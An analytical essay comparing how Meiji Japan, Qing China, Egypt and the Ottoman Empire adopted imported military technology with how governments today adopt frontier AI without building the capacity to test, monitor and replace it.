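# Adopting powerful technology without building state capacity to oversee it: nineteenth-century modernization and frontier AI

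## What does it mean to adopt a technology without the capacity to oversee it?

A government that buys a battleship gets a hull, engines and guns, but to use them for twenty years it also needs a trained crew, a dockyard that can repair the ship, shells of the right calibre, enough revenue to pay for all this each year, and eventually a second ship. In the nineteenth century, many states outside the industrial West bought warships, rifles, railways and factories, but they differed greatly in how much of this supporting capacity they acquired. Japan grew stronger, while Qing China lost a war to Japan, and Egypt and the Ottoman Empire lost control of part of their revenues to foreign creditors.

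Governments are now adopting frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time. Some are adopting it faster than they build the means to test, monitor and replace it. Whether they can learn anything from nineteenth-century modernization depends on what went wrong then. To judge that, we first need to define a few terms.

### Capacity, adoption and hollowing out

State capacity is a government's ability to carry out its decisions, including raising revenue, administering and enforcing. For example, when Japan's new Meiji government made military service universal after 1868, its officials had to find the young men of every village and get them to barracks. The economic historians Noel Johnson and Mark Koyama, quoted in the critical essay *"State Capacity" is Sleight of Hand*, divide state capacity into the ability to enforce rules across the whole territory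 and the ability to raise enough tax to carry out policy. They distinguish it from the size of government, since a large and bloated public sector may be bad at getting things done.

Fiscal capacity, one part of state capacity, is the ability to assess, collect and account for revenue. A state with a navy soon needs it, because a navy costs money every year. The Ottomans consistently adopted Western naval technology and regularly sought European advice, but Aksan finds in *Islam-Christian Transfers of Military Technology, 1730–1918* that lack of financing held back naval reform more than cultural resistance did. Money was also the hardest thing for a government to get quickly. It could buy a cruiser from a British yard and have it within a few years, but it could not buy a working tax service. Besley and Persson's *The Origins of State Capacity* models legal and fiscal capacity as the product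 of past investment and as a limit on the policies a government can choose today.

Technical oversight capacity is narrower. It consists of the staff, knowledge, access and authority to specify, test, monitor, correct and withdraw a technology the state uses. In the early 1870s Li Hongzhang, the Qing statesman most closely associated with military reform, refused to issue his army with breech-loading rifles from China's own arsenals because they were substandard. His refusal required someone who could tell a bad rifle from a good one, and the standing to act on that judgment. *Exploring AI Capabilities in Participatory Budgeting within Smart Cities* (2025) gives a similar list for AI: a state needs the technical competence to select, implement, customize and monitor its systems. Authority without knowledge is not enough. Engin, Gordon and colleagues (2026) point out in *Governing Well in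 the Algorithmic Age* that a regulator can order a company to be transparent and still be unable to judge whether its system is transparent.

Adoption means acquiring a technology and putting it to use. The Qing adopted European naval technology when they set up dockyards, bought ironclads abroad and apprenticed students to naval schools, a programme that the Max Planck Institute for the History of Science's *Agents of Violence* project studied. Absorption also requires learning a technology well enough to maintain, adapt and replace it without its original supplier. Japan brought in a German military mission under Jacob Meckel in 1885, and by the early 1890s its army no longer needed foreign assistance.

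A state is hollowed out when it keeps its formal authority but loses the practical ability to run, pay for or refuse what it depends on. In the late 1870s, Egypt's ruler still reigned, but foreign officials supervised the revenue. *The Chancellor Trap* (Niu, 2026) describes a much older case, from imperial China, in which rulers lost control of information rather than money. After the An Lushan Rebellion of the eighth century, the Tang emperors wanted military orders to travel faster than the regular bureaucracy could carry them, so they gave the work to palace eunuchs. The eunuchs began as messengers, but in time they decided which reports reached the emperor first, and so which problems counted as urgent, even though no emperor had given up any formal power. Niu thinks AI systems that rank documents and draft decisions could come to occupy the same position.

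### Guns, treaties and loans

In the mid-seventeenth century, Qing and western European weapons were roughly comparable. By the nineteenth, Western weapons were far better. Western factories had machine tools precise enough to make interchangeable parts, and between the 1850s and the 1880s Western armies gradually replaced muzzle-loading rifles with breech-loaders, which a soldier could fire about four times as fast. Manufacturers could produce more than their home governments could use, so they looked for customers abroad. *Rulers, Guns, and Money*, a history of the arms trade, attributes the growth of both supply and demand to industrialization and imperialism.

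Almost anyone could buy modern weapons in the nineteenth century. *Arms and the State* shows that the British manufacturer William Armstrong's companies sold to both sides in the American Civil War, to Egypt, the Ottoman Empire and Italy in the 1860s, and to China and Japan in the two decades after that. Access to modern weapons therefore cannot by itself explain why the fortunes of Japan, China, Egypt and the Ottoman Empire diverged. Some sellers did gain power over their buyers. The German government lobbied hard for German arms companies in Istanbul, and according to Insight Turkey's review of *Arming the Sultan*, those companies ended up with a monopoly in the Ottoman market. This is one form of supplier dependence, meaning a buyer's inability to operate, judge or replace a technology without the firm or state that provides it.

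The unequal treaties, which Western powers often imposed by force, further narrowed the buyers' choices by limiting their control over tariffs and their jurisdiction over foreigners. A government bound by one could not freely raise import duties to pay for a fleet or to protect a new factory from competition. Japan had signed such treaties too.

Governments used foreign loans to buy what their revenue could not cover. When Japanese troops landed in southern Taiwan in May 1874, the Qing commissioner Shen Baozhen asked for 15,000 Remington rifles on the advice of Prosper Giquel, a Frenchman who worked for the Qing at the Fuzhou dockyard. Giquel also did the buying, and could find only 6,000. To pay for its preparations, the court turned to the Hongkong and Shanghai Bank for its first public loan. Lenders and arms dealers often tied loans to arms purchases, and a government buying in a crisis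 is badly placed to compare models or negotiate interest.

Arms sales also fell quickly when a customer could not pay. Krupp, the German steel and arms firm, had done well in China in the 1880s and early 1890s. *Fried. Krupp's 'Chinese Trade' prior to the First World War, 1895–1914* (Skřivan, 2024) shows that after 1895 China owed war reparations to Japan and had no money left for weapons, and that even sending German advisers brought the firm little business.

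### Did capacity come first?

*Importing the European Army* (Ralston, 1990) follows Russia, the Ottoman Empire, Egypt, China and Japan as they remade their armed forces along European lines in the three centuries after 1600. Ralston argues that this military borrowing was the major force driving them to adopt European administrative, economic and cultural modes as well. On this account, the army came first, and the rest of the state changed to support it. If so, it is harder to conclude that a state's capacity determined whether it made good use of what it imported, because importing could itself change that capacity.

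Soldiers who drill all year expect regular pay, so the treasury needs a steady supply of cash and officials who will send it in. Gunners need mathematics, so the state needs schools. *The non-western world responds to imperialism, 1850–1914* (2012) likewise finds that fighting in the Western way required massive investment and dramatic political, educational and social change. It judges most attempts at best partly successful and many a waste of resources. But it also describes cases where the weapons strengthened the state that bought them. In Morocco, a few Krupp guns guaranteed that the sultan's yearly expedition would collect its tribute quickly. Elsewhere, reformed armies put down the opposition to further reform.

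State capacity may be a result of adoption as well as a condition for it. In *Best Practices and Elite Belief*, Haym and Motin (2025) put more weight on capacity as a condition. In their account, a state needs an efficient bureaucracy to hold its own against a military threat, and they try to explain why Meiji Japan modernized its state when Qing China failed to. Both views can be true of the same country at different times, but they imply different advice. A government should build capacity before adopting a technology if capacity has to come first, but if adoption creates the pressure to build capacity, a government that waits may never start. The historical record is also hard to interpret, because a strong bureaucracy alongside a strong army does not show which produced the other, and weak capacity may itself have had deeper causes.

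The examples suggest a limit to Ralston's mechanism, though he does not claim this himself. Adopting a technology may build a state's power to coerce well before it builds the capacity for oversight. The Moroccan guns helped the sultan collect tribute, but his officials did not learn from them how to keep accounts or judge whether the next gun from Krupp was worth its price.

### Four tests of whether a state grew stronger

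Four questions separate the states that gained from those that did not:

- Did the state's forces perform in war?
- Did the government keep control of its revenue?
- Did its own people replace the foreign experts?
- Could it make the equipment, or at least maintain it?

No single test is enough to show whether a state can oversee a technology it adopts. The outcome of a war depends on the enemy as well as on the state's own army, and a state can stay solvent by not buying the technology.

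| State | War | Revenue | Foreign experts | Equipment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | Beat China, 1894–95 | Kept control | Largely replaced them by the 1890s | Made and repaired much of its own, but still bought large warships |
| China | Lost to Japan, 1894–95 | Pledged customs income to lenders | Still employed them | Ran arsenals, but kept importing |
| Egypt | Lost to Ethiopia, 1875–76, and to Britain, 1882 | Creditors' officials took control from 1876 | Still employed them | Imported most modern arms |
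| Ottoman Empire | Lost to Russia, 1877–78 | Creditors' administration collected part of it from 1881 | Still employed them in 1914 | Imported most modern arms |

The answers depend on the date. According to StrategyPage's review of *Khedive Ismail's Army*, the reforms that Muhammad Ali began and that matured under his grandson Ismail produced efficient armed forces and an empire that for a time reached into the Sudan and the Horn of Africa. An observer in 1870 could reasonably have counted Egypt as a success. Japan's record is also imperfect, since its largest warships still came from foreign yards. For that reason, a country can pass the fourth test by either maintaining or manufacturing the technology.

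### What governments do with frontier AI

A government can deploy frontier AI in several quite different ways. The most common is the office assistant, a chatbot that drafts, summarizes and searches. The US Defense Department opened a portal called GenAI.mil in December 2025, and it now offers staff Google's Gemini, OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok. *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'* (Harper, 2026) quotes a senior official, James Mazol, as saying that 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel had used the portal and that about half a million did so nearly every day. Roughly 80,000 had been using generative AI when the second Trump administration took office. A day later, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reported a weekly figure larger than Mazol's total. The officials' figures do not quite agree, but adoption clearly reached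 this scale in under a year.

By the spring of 2026, Defense Department staff had used GenAI.mil to create 100,000 agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. In September the department's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said the department was now looking at how to change its approach to integrating agents and mapping their workflows. Stanley also said that a lack of capacity "scares me", but he meant computing power. Mazol said frontier models would spread to the department's secret and top-secret networks.

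Intelligence analysis is already a form of delegation. Martin, a counterintelligence analyst writing under a pen name in the CIA's own journal, describes intelligence in *AI and Expertise* as decision-makers handing over their senses and sense-making to a service that can be where they cannot. An analyst who gives part of the reading to an AI model delegates a second time. DiMolfetta (2026), in *CIA will take 'smart risks' and 'course correct' as it adopts AI*, reported that the CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, has said the agency cannot wait for a risk-free approach to new technology because none exists.

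Targeting support is the use with the least room for error. The US military's Maven Smart System, from the software company Palantir, helps commanders find and choose targets. Harper also reported that more than 100,000 personnel use it.

Civilian agencies are also adopting AI. *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025), by the US government's audit office (GAO), reports that generative AI uses at 11 agencies rose from 32 in 2023 to 282 in 2024. Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) reports that AI uses of all kinds rose from 1,757 in 2024 to 3,611 in 2025. However, only 1,818 of those 3,611 had reached a pilot or deployment, and many entries in the full count involve data analytics or prediction, which need not use a frontier model.

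### Why the comparison is worth testing

In the nineteenth century, states facing a threat bought technology in a hurry and put off building the staff and revenue to manage it. Parts of that pattern are visible now. Ratcliffe has argued for speed, and Graham reported that the Pentagon's top AI officer said a slowdown in AI development would be "unilateral disarmament". Meanwhile, Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, observes that the US government is cutting its expert workforce just as it adopts AI, with 445 of those 3,611 uses officially "high-impact". Xavier (2026), in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, draws on digital government research to argue that buying the software is the smaller part of the job, and that results depend on changes in routines, structures and accountability. Qing officials faced a similar problem when they tried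 to run arsenals.

The resemblance is closer for countries that do not make frontier models. In *The Race Worth Winning*, Leicht and Ball (2026) urge middle powers to compete in adoption by adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) warns that dependence on AI under American or Chinese control would expose those countries' economic and political systems to decisions made elsewhere.

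None of these works compares government AI with the arsenals and fleets of the nineteenth century. *Technological Progress in Chinese Political Culture*, a 2025 essay in American Affairs, presents the Qing reformers as a lesson for the present but does not discuss AI. It compares the reformers with Americans who want their government to rebuild industry, and likens high American costs in shipbuilding and batteries to the Qing's inability to make rifles as cheaply as Europe. It is about the danger of a country caring too little about technology, rather than a government adopting technology faster than it can check it. A comparison with government AI would still share the essay's premise that a state needs officials who understand the technology.

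The comparison with AI is therefore an inference, and the four tests provide a way to check it. For a ministry that relies on a supplier's model, the tests are whether the system works when the stakes are high, whether the ministry still controls what it pays, whether its own staff can do the work of the supplier's engineers, and whether it could keep the service going if the supplier withdrew.

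## How did Japan learn to run and replace what it imported?

In the 1850s several of Japan's feudal domains tried to build Western-style ships. Their shipwrights had no screws, so they used ordinary nails, and in rough seas the hulls worked loose and leaked. Hashimoto's *Historical Essays on Japanese Technology* takes this detail from the official history of the Yokosuka dockyard. French engineers built the dockyard in the 1860s, and by 1876 it had dismissed its last French employee.

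Japan was then a poor farming country with low wages, and its treaties with the Western powers resembled China's. Its government changed hands in 1868, and most of its famous reforms followed within seven years.

### Central control, taxes and schools

Under the Tokugawa shogunate, the military government that had ruled since the 1600s, domains such as Satsuma and Saga built their own furnaces and ships, and the shogunate armed itself partly against them. The men who overthrew the shogunate governed in the name of Emperor Meiji. Their new government confiscated the Western-style factories and mines of both the shogunate and the domains. It set up a Ministry of Public Works in 1870 to run them, according to *Industry*, a chapter of a National Diet Library online exhibition. In 1871 it replaced the domains with prefectures.

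Then an 1873 ordinance changed the land tax from a share of each year's rice harvest to 3 percent of the land's assessed value, so a farmer who grew more rice did not owe more. The idea came from Kanda Takahira, an official who had translated a book on economics under the shogunate. Juhász, Sakabe and Weinstein (2025) calculate in *Codification, Technology Absorption, and the Globalization of the Industrial Revolution* that by 1884 Japan raised eight times as much tax per head as China. Education took 11 percent of the Japanese budget in 1880. Spending the same amount per head would have used up nearly all of China's revenue.

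Even in Japan, some of the spending came before the revenue. Real government spending tripled between 1871 and 1874, too early for the new tax to have paid for all of it.

Conscription also began in 1873. It ended the samurai's monopoly on bearing arms and gave the army a yearly intake of young men, whom it examined in reading and arithmetic. Compulsory elementary schooling had started the year before, against the wishes of many parents. The Ministry of Education admitted in an 1877 report that people "do not yet see education as useful". In 1874 only 40 percent of boys and 15 percent of girls attended, but by 1890 attendance had risen to 91 and 72 percent.

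Juhász and colleagues conclude that most young Japanese men could have read a technical book by the 1880s. That seems too early. Their literacy figures, above 90 percent in all but one prefecture, are for army recruits in 1909, who had started school in the 1890s. In 1879, only 58 percent of boys went to school. However, not every worker in a cotton mill needed to be able to read the manual.

### Foreign experts on fixed terms

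One of the shogunate's purchasing agents had advised sending a foreign instructor, "a live machine", home with every machine bought. The Meiji government did this on a large scale, hiring 2,400 foreigners over the period. They supplied 9,506 person-years of work, or about four years each. More than half of that time went to schools and colleges or to the ministries building railways, telegraphs and other networks. Native English speakers supplied 59 percent of the total.

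Foreign advisers were expensive. Their pay took about 2 percent of all government spending in 1876, and in 1879 it equalled two-thirds of the public works budget. Their contracts were short, so the expense was temporary. The company history of the Sumitomo group, which owned the Besshi copper mine, describes a French engineer named Larroque who came for 22 months, surveyed the mine and left a detailed plan for modernizing it. The same history counts 520 foreign advisers in the national government's service in 1874 and 1875.

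Meanwhile, the government was training their successors. In 1871 it sent about a hundred officials and students abroad for two years on the Iwakura Mission. At about the same time it founded the Imperial College of Engineering under Henry Dyer, a young Scot who taught in English from British manuals and sent students on long placements in mines and companies. Some British observers expected little of this. In 1880 a reviewer in *The Engineer*, a London trade journal, wrote that Japan's experiment with university education "may not improbably in the end collapse".

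### Yokosuka, from French to Japanese direction

In 1865, the shogunate agreed to build the Yokosuka shipyard, about 60 kilometres south of Tokyo. The shogunate's treasurer, Oguri Tadamasa, asked the French envoy Léon Roches for help. A colleague later recalled that Oguri found the French more courteous than their rivals, and thought the yard would be worth having even if the shogunate fell, since it would leave "a house for sale with godown" (warehouse). Roches had commercial reasons to help. France wanted Japanese silk, and he told his foreign minister that Japan would become France's market as China had become Britain's.

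The French chose François-Léonce Verny to direct the work. He was a 27-year-old naval engineer who had just finished a smaller yard at Ningbo in China. His plan gave the French control of nearly everything. Japanese craftsmen had to obey French engineers and "never state their own opinions", and a French accountant would check even the purchases that Japanese officials made. But the plan also provided for a school, because Verny expected trained Japanese to take over eventually.

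By 1866 Verny had recruited 43 French staff for Yokosuka. A repair works at Yokohama had another 16, including seven he had first meant for Yokosuka. Verny earned $833 a month, and the ordinary French founders and mechanics earned $75. According to *François Léonce Verny and the Beginning of the 'Modern' Technical Education*, the machine tools came from the Netherlands, Britain and France. Mouri and Kikuchi (2023) traced the steam hammers to the Glasgow firm Glen and Ross, whose hammers reached Japan via Rotterdam.

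The first dock opened in 1867. Verny looked for Japanese materials to replace imports. A French chemist tested ores from across the country and found clay good enough for the yard's bricks, and one of Oguri's subordinates learned to make waterproofing for hulls.

The Meiji government might easily have closed the yard. A French officer, Jules Brunet, had fought against the new government alongside the shogun's supporters (Weinberg de Touchet, 2010, *L'arsenal de Yokosuka et la modernisation de la construction navale*). Instead, the government kept Verny but ended his control of the money. The two sides now managed the accounts jointly, and Verny had to consult Japanese officials before buying anything. Expenses fell, and some of the French staff resigned over their pay. The officials began by overseeing spending because they could check a bill but could not yet judge a ship's design.

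In 1872 the new Navy Ministry took over the yard, and Japanese officers began to direct it jointly with the French. The ministry's naval bureau complained that skilled Japanese craftsmen resented taking orders on every detail. It also thought that five or six foreign engineers could do the work of the thirty-odd then employed. The ministry agreed and dismissed French staff whenever it could. Hashimoto writes that all of them, including Verny, had gone by 1876, though Weinberg de Touchet dates the end of the French stay to 1877. The French government, preoccupied after its defeat by Prussia, did nothing to keep them.

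The Japanese replacements were not entirely ready. The new government had closed Verny's school to save money and reopened it in 1870 only after two leading politicians, Ito Hirobumi and Okuma Shigenobu, objected. None of the earliest engineering students became a naval engineer, and most ended up as interpreters or managers. Tatsumi Hajime, who entered the reopened school in 1870 at 13, belonged to the first class that produced naval engineers. His class finished in 1877, after Verny had left, and then went to Cherbourg for further training. Tatsumi returned to Japan in 1881.

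So for about five years the yard had neither its French directors nor the naval engineers the school had trained to succeed them. The date of the handover seems to have depended more on cost and control than on the students' progress. The navy filled part of the gap with British engineers, whom it hired in growing numbers after 1878. The school's course for technicians dropped French and switched to translated textbooks. In 1878 the yard published a textbook of plane geometry. About 100 students had graduated by the time the school closed in 1888, according to JACAR, Japan's online archive of Asian historical records.

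That was a small number, but it changed how the navy dealt with foreign suppliers. About ten years after Verny's departure, the navy invited another Frenchman, Louis-Émile Bertin, to design warships. Yokosuka's graduates worked as his assistants, and the navy sent Tatsumi back to France to supervise the building of battleships Bertin had designed. Japan still depended on a foreign designer and a foreign yard, but it now had the technical capacity to oversee the work, because its own engineer was in the yard checking it. That oversight did not guarantee a good purchase, and Bertin's three ships proved to be of very limited use in the war of 1894.

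The yard's budget does not explain its success. In 1871 the director of construction at China's Fuzhou dockyard visited Verny, who wrote home enviously that Fuzhou had three times as much to spend.

### Rival advisers

Japan never depended on one foreign power for its armed forces. French officers trained the shogunate's army and then, for a time, the Meiji army, before the Germans replaced them. The navy followed the British. Neads (2021) argues in *Rival principals and shrewd agents* that the rivalry between these powers gave Japan a way to avoid the conditions that usually come with military help.

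A state that trains and equips a foreign army wants it to fight in a particular way and serve the trainer's interests, and can attach conditions to its help to secure this. In theory, stricter conditions should produce a closer copy of the trainer's own army. But a recipient can refuse the conditions if another power offers similar help. Japan could do this because Britain, France and others all wanted influence there. In Neads's words, recipients that do this "trade functionality for sovereignty". They stay independent, but they assemble an army from parts of several systems that may not work well together.

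Yokosuka had a minor case of this problem. The French had built it on the metric system, while Japan's other naval facilities used British measurements. Its students learned engineering in French, although the rest of the navy followed British practice. In 1878 the yard announced a gradual change to the British system. A British adviser later recommended a single system of measurement for the whole navy, but the yard kept the metric system because it made calculation easier.

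Japan did not always choose this division of labour, however. The shogunate had asked Roches to train both its army and its navy, but he declined the naval role to avoid offending Britain and told the Japanese to ask the British instead. Rivalry between foreign suppliers also cannot have been enough on its own for Japan to succeed, since British and German firms both sold arms to China, whose programme did much worse.

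### Failures, and reforms that changed little

The state ran several of its model factories at a loss. The best known is the Tomioka silk mill, which the government opened in 1872 with French machinery and experts to improve the quality of Japan's main export. The National Diet Library describes its management under the state as inadequate, and in 1893 the government transferred it to the Mitsui business group. But the mill succeeded in training workers. Wada Ei, a samurai's daughter, spent a little over a year there in 1873 and 1874, then went home and taught the women at a new private mill. Other trainees took their skills to other regions.

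The Ikuno mine had a worse start. Prospectors with inherited rights to dig there resented the government for taking it over. In 1871 a fire destroyed most of the new equipment. The supervisor imposed severe punishments and rebuilt what had burned. More generally, the National Diet Library says the Ministry of Public Works' enterprises were fragile because the ministry rushed to bring in Western techniques. The government abolished the ministry in 1885, and many of the enterprises passed to private owners.

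Economists have had trouble finding the benefits of the other reforms too. In a 2000 study discussed by Juhász and colleagues, Sussman and Yafeh looked at how investors reacted to them. The great majority, including the founding of the Bank of Japan, the constitution and the first parliamentary elections, "produced no quantitatively significant market response". Only the land tax reform and the adoption of the gold standard mattered to investors. This is a narrow test, since a new school can be useful without immediately making a government's debts safer. But studies of Meiji banking, railways and subsidized companies have not found large gains either.

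The shift in Japan's exports is harder to explain away. Manufactures made up about a quarter of exports between 1868 and 1883, with no upward trend, but about 60 percent by 1896. This was a larger shift than in any other economy in the study between 1880 and 1910. Japan had opened to trade in 1858 and had most of its big reforms in place by 1875, so if the reforms caused the shift, their effect on exports was slow to appear.

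### Technical books in Japanese

Juhász and colleagues think another obstacle until the 1880s was that Japanese manufacturers could not read about the machines. The November 2025 version of their study is the most thorough test so far of codification, which means writing down technical knowledge in a form and language that local users can read.

The first obstacle was vocabulary. Japanese had no words for the railway, the steam engine or the telegraph, and translators needed to agree on one new word for each. Soon after American warships arrived in 1853, the shogunate set up an Institute of Barbarian Books to produce dictionaries. Its translators built new terms from Chinese characters that literate Japanese already knew, so "telegraph" became *denshin*, or "electric message". The institute printed only 200 copies of its first English dictionary in 1862, but a larger printing followed in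 1866 and a much bigger dictionary in 1871. The number of new words entering Japanese each year rose from about 100 before the 1860s to more than 1,000 after 1871.

The lack of a dictionary slowed work on one early cotton mill. Ishikawa Masatatsu, a technical adviser to the lord of Satsuma, needed to read an English book on spinning, but he could read Dutch and not English. Translating the book into Dutch took a year. The mill opened in 1867, eleven years after the lord hired him.

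To measure codification, the economists searched library catalogues for technical books in 33 languages. They counted works on industry, technology, agriculture, commerce and applied science, but not pure science or medicine. In 1870, 84 percent of these books were in English, French, German or Italian. Arabic had 71. Japanese had no more than most other languages outside western Europe, but the number of Japanese books grew from 706 in 1880 to 2,823 in 1890, when only English and French had more.

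The government did much of the early translation. The economists found biographies for some of the people who translated technical books into Japanese between 1870 and 1885, and 74 percent of those translators were government employees. Private publishers had little reason to pay for a translation that a competitor could paraphrase.

The next step was to work out which industries had the most to learn. The economists collected 460 English-language manuals, most of them from the mid-nineteenth century, on trades from cotton spinning to charcoal burning. They compared the words in each industry's manuals with the words in summaries of British patents from 1780 to 1852. Each set of texts becomes a long list of numbers, one for each word or pair of words, with less weight on words that appear everywhere. If P is the list for the patents and M the list for an industry's manuals, the industry's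 "British patent relevance" is the cosine of the angle between them:

relevance = (P · M) / (‖P‖ × ‖M‖)

The score is 0 if the two share no vocabulary and 1 if they use the same words in the same proportions. Textile yarn scored highest, at about 0.15. Lead, tea and charcoal scored around 0.01 or below, because the Industrial Revolution had barely changed how people produced them.

Finally, to measure how each industry had fared, the economists assembled trade figures at five-year intervals from 1880 to 1910 for 93 industries in 37 regions. They used the records of Japan, the United States, Belgium and Italy. Where a region had left no usable records, they used what these four countries had imported from it.

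In Japan, exports grew 12 percentage points faster a year in industries whose patent relevance was one standard deviation higher. Across the other regions combined, the relationship was slightly negative, at minus 3 points. Productivity in such Japanese industries also grew faster, by 1.2 points a year, but the economists used a model to infer productivity from the trade figures, so this is not separate evidence. Patent relevance accounts for only about 11 percent of the variation in growth among Japanese industries.

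To find out when the relationship appeared, the economists measured export growth from 1875 to a series of later years. Up to 1880, exports from Japanese industries close to British patents grew more slowly than those from other industries, as in most poor countries. The relationship had turned positive by 1890, though it was too weak to distinguish from chance. By 1895 it was strong and statistically significant. Reports in *The Engineer* fit these dates. In 1887, seven years after predicting failure, the journal was warning British exporters that they had to compete with Japanese manufacturers.

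### What else could explain the result

Comparing industries within the same country strengthens the design because it removes the effect of anything that helped all Japanese industries equally, such as a more stable government. A worldwide boom in cloth would have shown up in other countries as well. The score also depends on what could be learned from British patents rather than on what the Japanese chose to translate, so it cannot simply reflect officials picking industries that were already doing well. The result holds when the economists use later British patents or American ones, leave out textiles, or account for how much steam power each industry used.

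A rival cause would have to be specific to Japan, take effect from the 1880s and help the industries closest to British technology most. Trained engineers are an obvious candidate, since graduates of the new engineering colleges were entering industry in these years. The economist Serguey Braguinsky found that cotton mills with a college-educated engineer were more productive in the 1890s than mills without one. Many of those engineers had studied in English and did not need translations, but the big mills taught their workers from Japanese versions of a British machine maker's catalogues. Engineers and translated books probably complemented each other, and their effects cannot be separated using the trade figures.

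Industry may also have created some of the demand for books. By 1900 libraries held only 608 technical books catalogued as translations, well under a quarter of the number of Japanese technical books that existed in 1890. The 74 percent figure therefore describes the people behind a minority of the books. Some of the rest may have appeared because factories were already opening and their managers wanted technical books.

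The comparison with other countries is weaker than it first looks. Juhász and colleagues report that regions speaking English, French, German or Italian also did better in patent-heavy industries, by 7.8 percentage points relative to regions speaking other languages. But the relationship in those other regions was minus 7.0, so the net effect in the four-language group is less than one point. Those countries roughly kept their position in the new industries while others fell behind, and nowhere else resembled Japan. Juhász and colleagues suggest that the four-language countries had less left to learn from British patents. That is plausible, but it means the case for a large effect rests mostly on Japan.

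They call access to technical knowledge necessary but not sufficient for industrialization, and cite Communist China, which had over 30,000 technical books in Chinese by the early 1960s but incomes barely higher than in 1950. Even in Japan, codification depended on state capacity. The government employed most of the known translators, and it could afford them and the schools that taught people to read their work because it had learned to collect a land tax.

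## Why did China's modern arsenals and fleet fail in the war of 1894–95?

In 1872 a Japanese diplomat, Yanagihara Sakimitsu, bought twelve technical books from the Jiangnan Arsenal in Shanghai, on subjects from chemistry to mining. His government kept buying the arsenal's translations until 1877. China had begun translating and building earlier than Meiji Japan, and for a time it had achieved more. Historians call China's programme of arsenals, shipyards, schools and fleets the Self-Strengthening Movement. It began in 1861 and lasted until Japan defeated China in 1895.

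### Arsenals, books and battleships

The Taiping Rebellion of 1850–64 threatened the Qing dynasty's survival. The government won with armies that provincial officials raised in their own regions, and some of the same officials then built the arsenals and fleets. Jamison (2026), in *Dilemmas, Dilemmas*, treats this reliance on provincial officials as a sensible response to rebellion, but one that later left the navy divided.

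The Jiangnan Arsenal grew out of an American machine shop that Li Hongzhang took over in 1865, along with 600 of its workers. Elman (2004), in *Naval Warfare and the Refraction of China's Self-Strengthening Reforms*, writes that the arsenal built eleven ships and their engines between 1868 and 1876. By the end of 1873 it had also made 4,200 Remington breech-loading rifles, but they were worse than imported ones and cost more. By 1892 it employed nearly 3,000 people and had made ten quick-firing guns, a type of weapon that the northern fleet would badly lack two years later. But Rawlinson (2016), in *中国近代海軍の発展（1885～1894）*, a Japanese translation of two chapters from a 1967 history of the Chinese navy, reports that in 1889 the arsenal's workers made rifles mostly by hand while expensive machines stood unused.

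The Fuzhou shipyard began in 1866 with a plan to do without foreign experts after five years, and it nearly kept to that schedule. It launched fifteen ships under French direction between 1869 and early 1874, then ran without foreign technicians until 1897. Its school taught shipbuilding in French and navigation in English. The work was hard, and only 39 of the first 105 students in naval construction remained at the end of 1873. But between 1877 and 1886 the government sent 67 students to Europe, most of them from Fuzhou, to study subjects such as gunnery, hull design and navigation.

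China also made foreign knowledge available in Chinese, but the translations sold few copies for so large a country. By June 1879 the Jiangnan translators had published 98 works and sold 31,111 copies. A book on Krupp guns sold 904 copies in eight years. Even the arsenal's own language school avoided the translations. Elman thinks they may have had more influence in Japan than in China.

Li bought most of the ships for his northern fleet, the Beiyang Fleet, abroad. Its two German-built battleships, the *Dingyuan* and the *Zhenyuan*, each displaced more than 7,000 tons and carried four 12-inch guns. In 1885 he ordered four cruisers, two from Britain and two from Germany, and only two of the four had armour. When the court asked why, he answered that China should try various types. This was a reasonable hedge, because naval experts everywhere disagreed about which ships would win the next war.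 But Jamison points out that such a mixed fleet was hard to maintain and upgrade.

### The fleets in 1894

Foreign newspapers generally expected China to win. Its navy was larger on paper, and no Japanese ship matched its two battleships in size, armour or heavy guns. The table draws on Elman, Rawlinson, and Rhodes's *Same Water, Different Dreams* (2020), a study of the war's lessons for modern navies.

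| | China | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Whole navy | About 65 large ships and 43 torpedo boats, in four fleets | 32 warships and 23 torpedo boats, in one fleet |
| At the battle of the Yalu | 12 ships | 11 or 12 ships |
| Heaviest ships | Two battleships of over 7,000 tons | Smaller and less heavily armoured |
| Guns | Heavier single salvo | More quick-firing guns, with about three times the weight of fire over time |
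| Speed | Slower | Faster, with one cruiser capable of 23 knots |
| Age | No warships ordered abroad after 1887 | Nine of 21 fast ships bought or built since 1889 |

The war began over Korea. On 25 July 1894, before either side had declared war, Japanese warships attacked Chinese ships bringing reinforcements to the Korean port of Asan and sank a transport. The Japanese army took Pyongyang on 16 September. The next day the main fleets met near the mouth of the Yalu River, where the Japanese destroyed five Chinese ships and lost none. By the end of November they had taken the naval base at Port Arthur from land. In February 1895 they captured Weihaiwei, the Chinese fleet's last refuge, and destroyed or seized the ships in its harbour. China then gave up Taiwan and agreed to pay a large indemnity.

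Gunnery helps explain the Chinese defeat at the Yalu. Elman reports that the Chinese 12-inch guns scored ten hits from 197 rounds, about 5 percent, and their smaller guns scored 58 from 482, or 12 percent. Japanese gunners hit about 15 percent of the time, but their larger advantage was in how many rounds they could fire. Their quick-firing guns killed crews and started fires on deck, so they did not need to pierce the battleships' armour.

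The Chinese crews had a working knowledge of their equipment. Philo McGiffin, an American adviser on the *Zhenyuan*, described their preparations in an 1895 article for The Century Illustrated Monthly Magazine. The crews removed spare woodwork and the thin shields over the heavy guns, because a shell that would otherwise have passed overhead could burst inside a shield and kill everyone in it. Many shells did pass close over the gunners' heads.

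### Who paid for the fleet and its refits?

Li never had a dependable source of money. Chen (2013), in *A Study on the Size of Beiyang Coastal Defense Expenditures (1875-1894)*, uses Li's collected papers and unpublished palace archives to add up what the government raised for coastal defence in the north. The total for the twenty years was 43.21 million taels of silver (a tael was worth about 1.4 silver dollars), about half of what Japan spent on its navy. The comparison is rough because the Chinese figure includes forts on land and leaves out the other three fleets. Still, it is the fullest count available, and includes six gunboats and several sets of forts that earlier historians had missed.

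Funding was also irregular. Chen finds that the government raised most of the money during crises with Russia or Japan and never made a long-term plan. Irregular funding was better suited to buying ships than to maintaining them.

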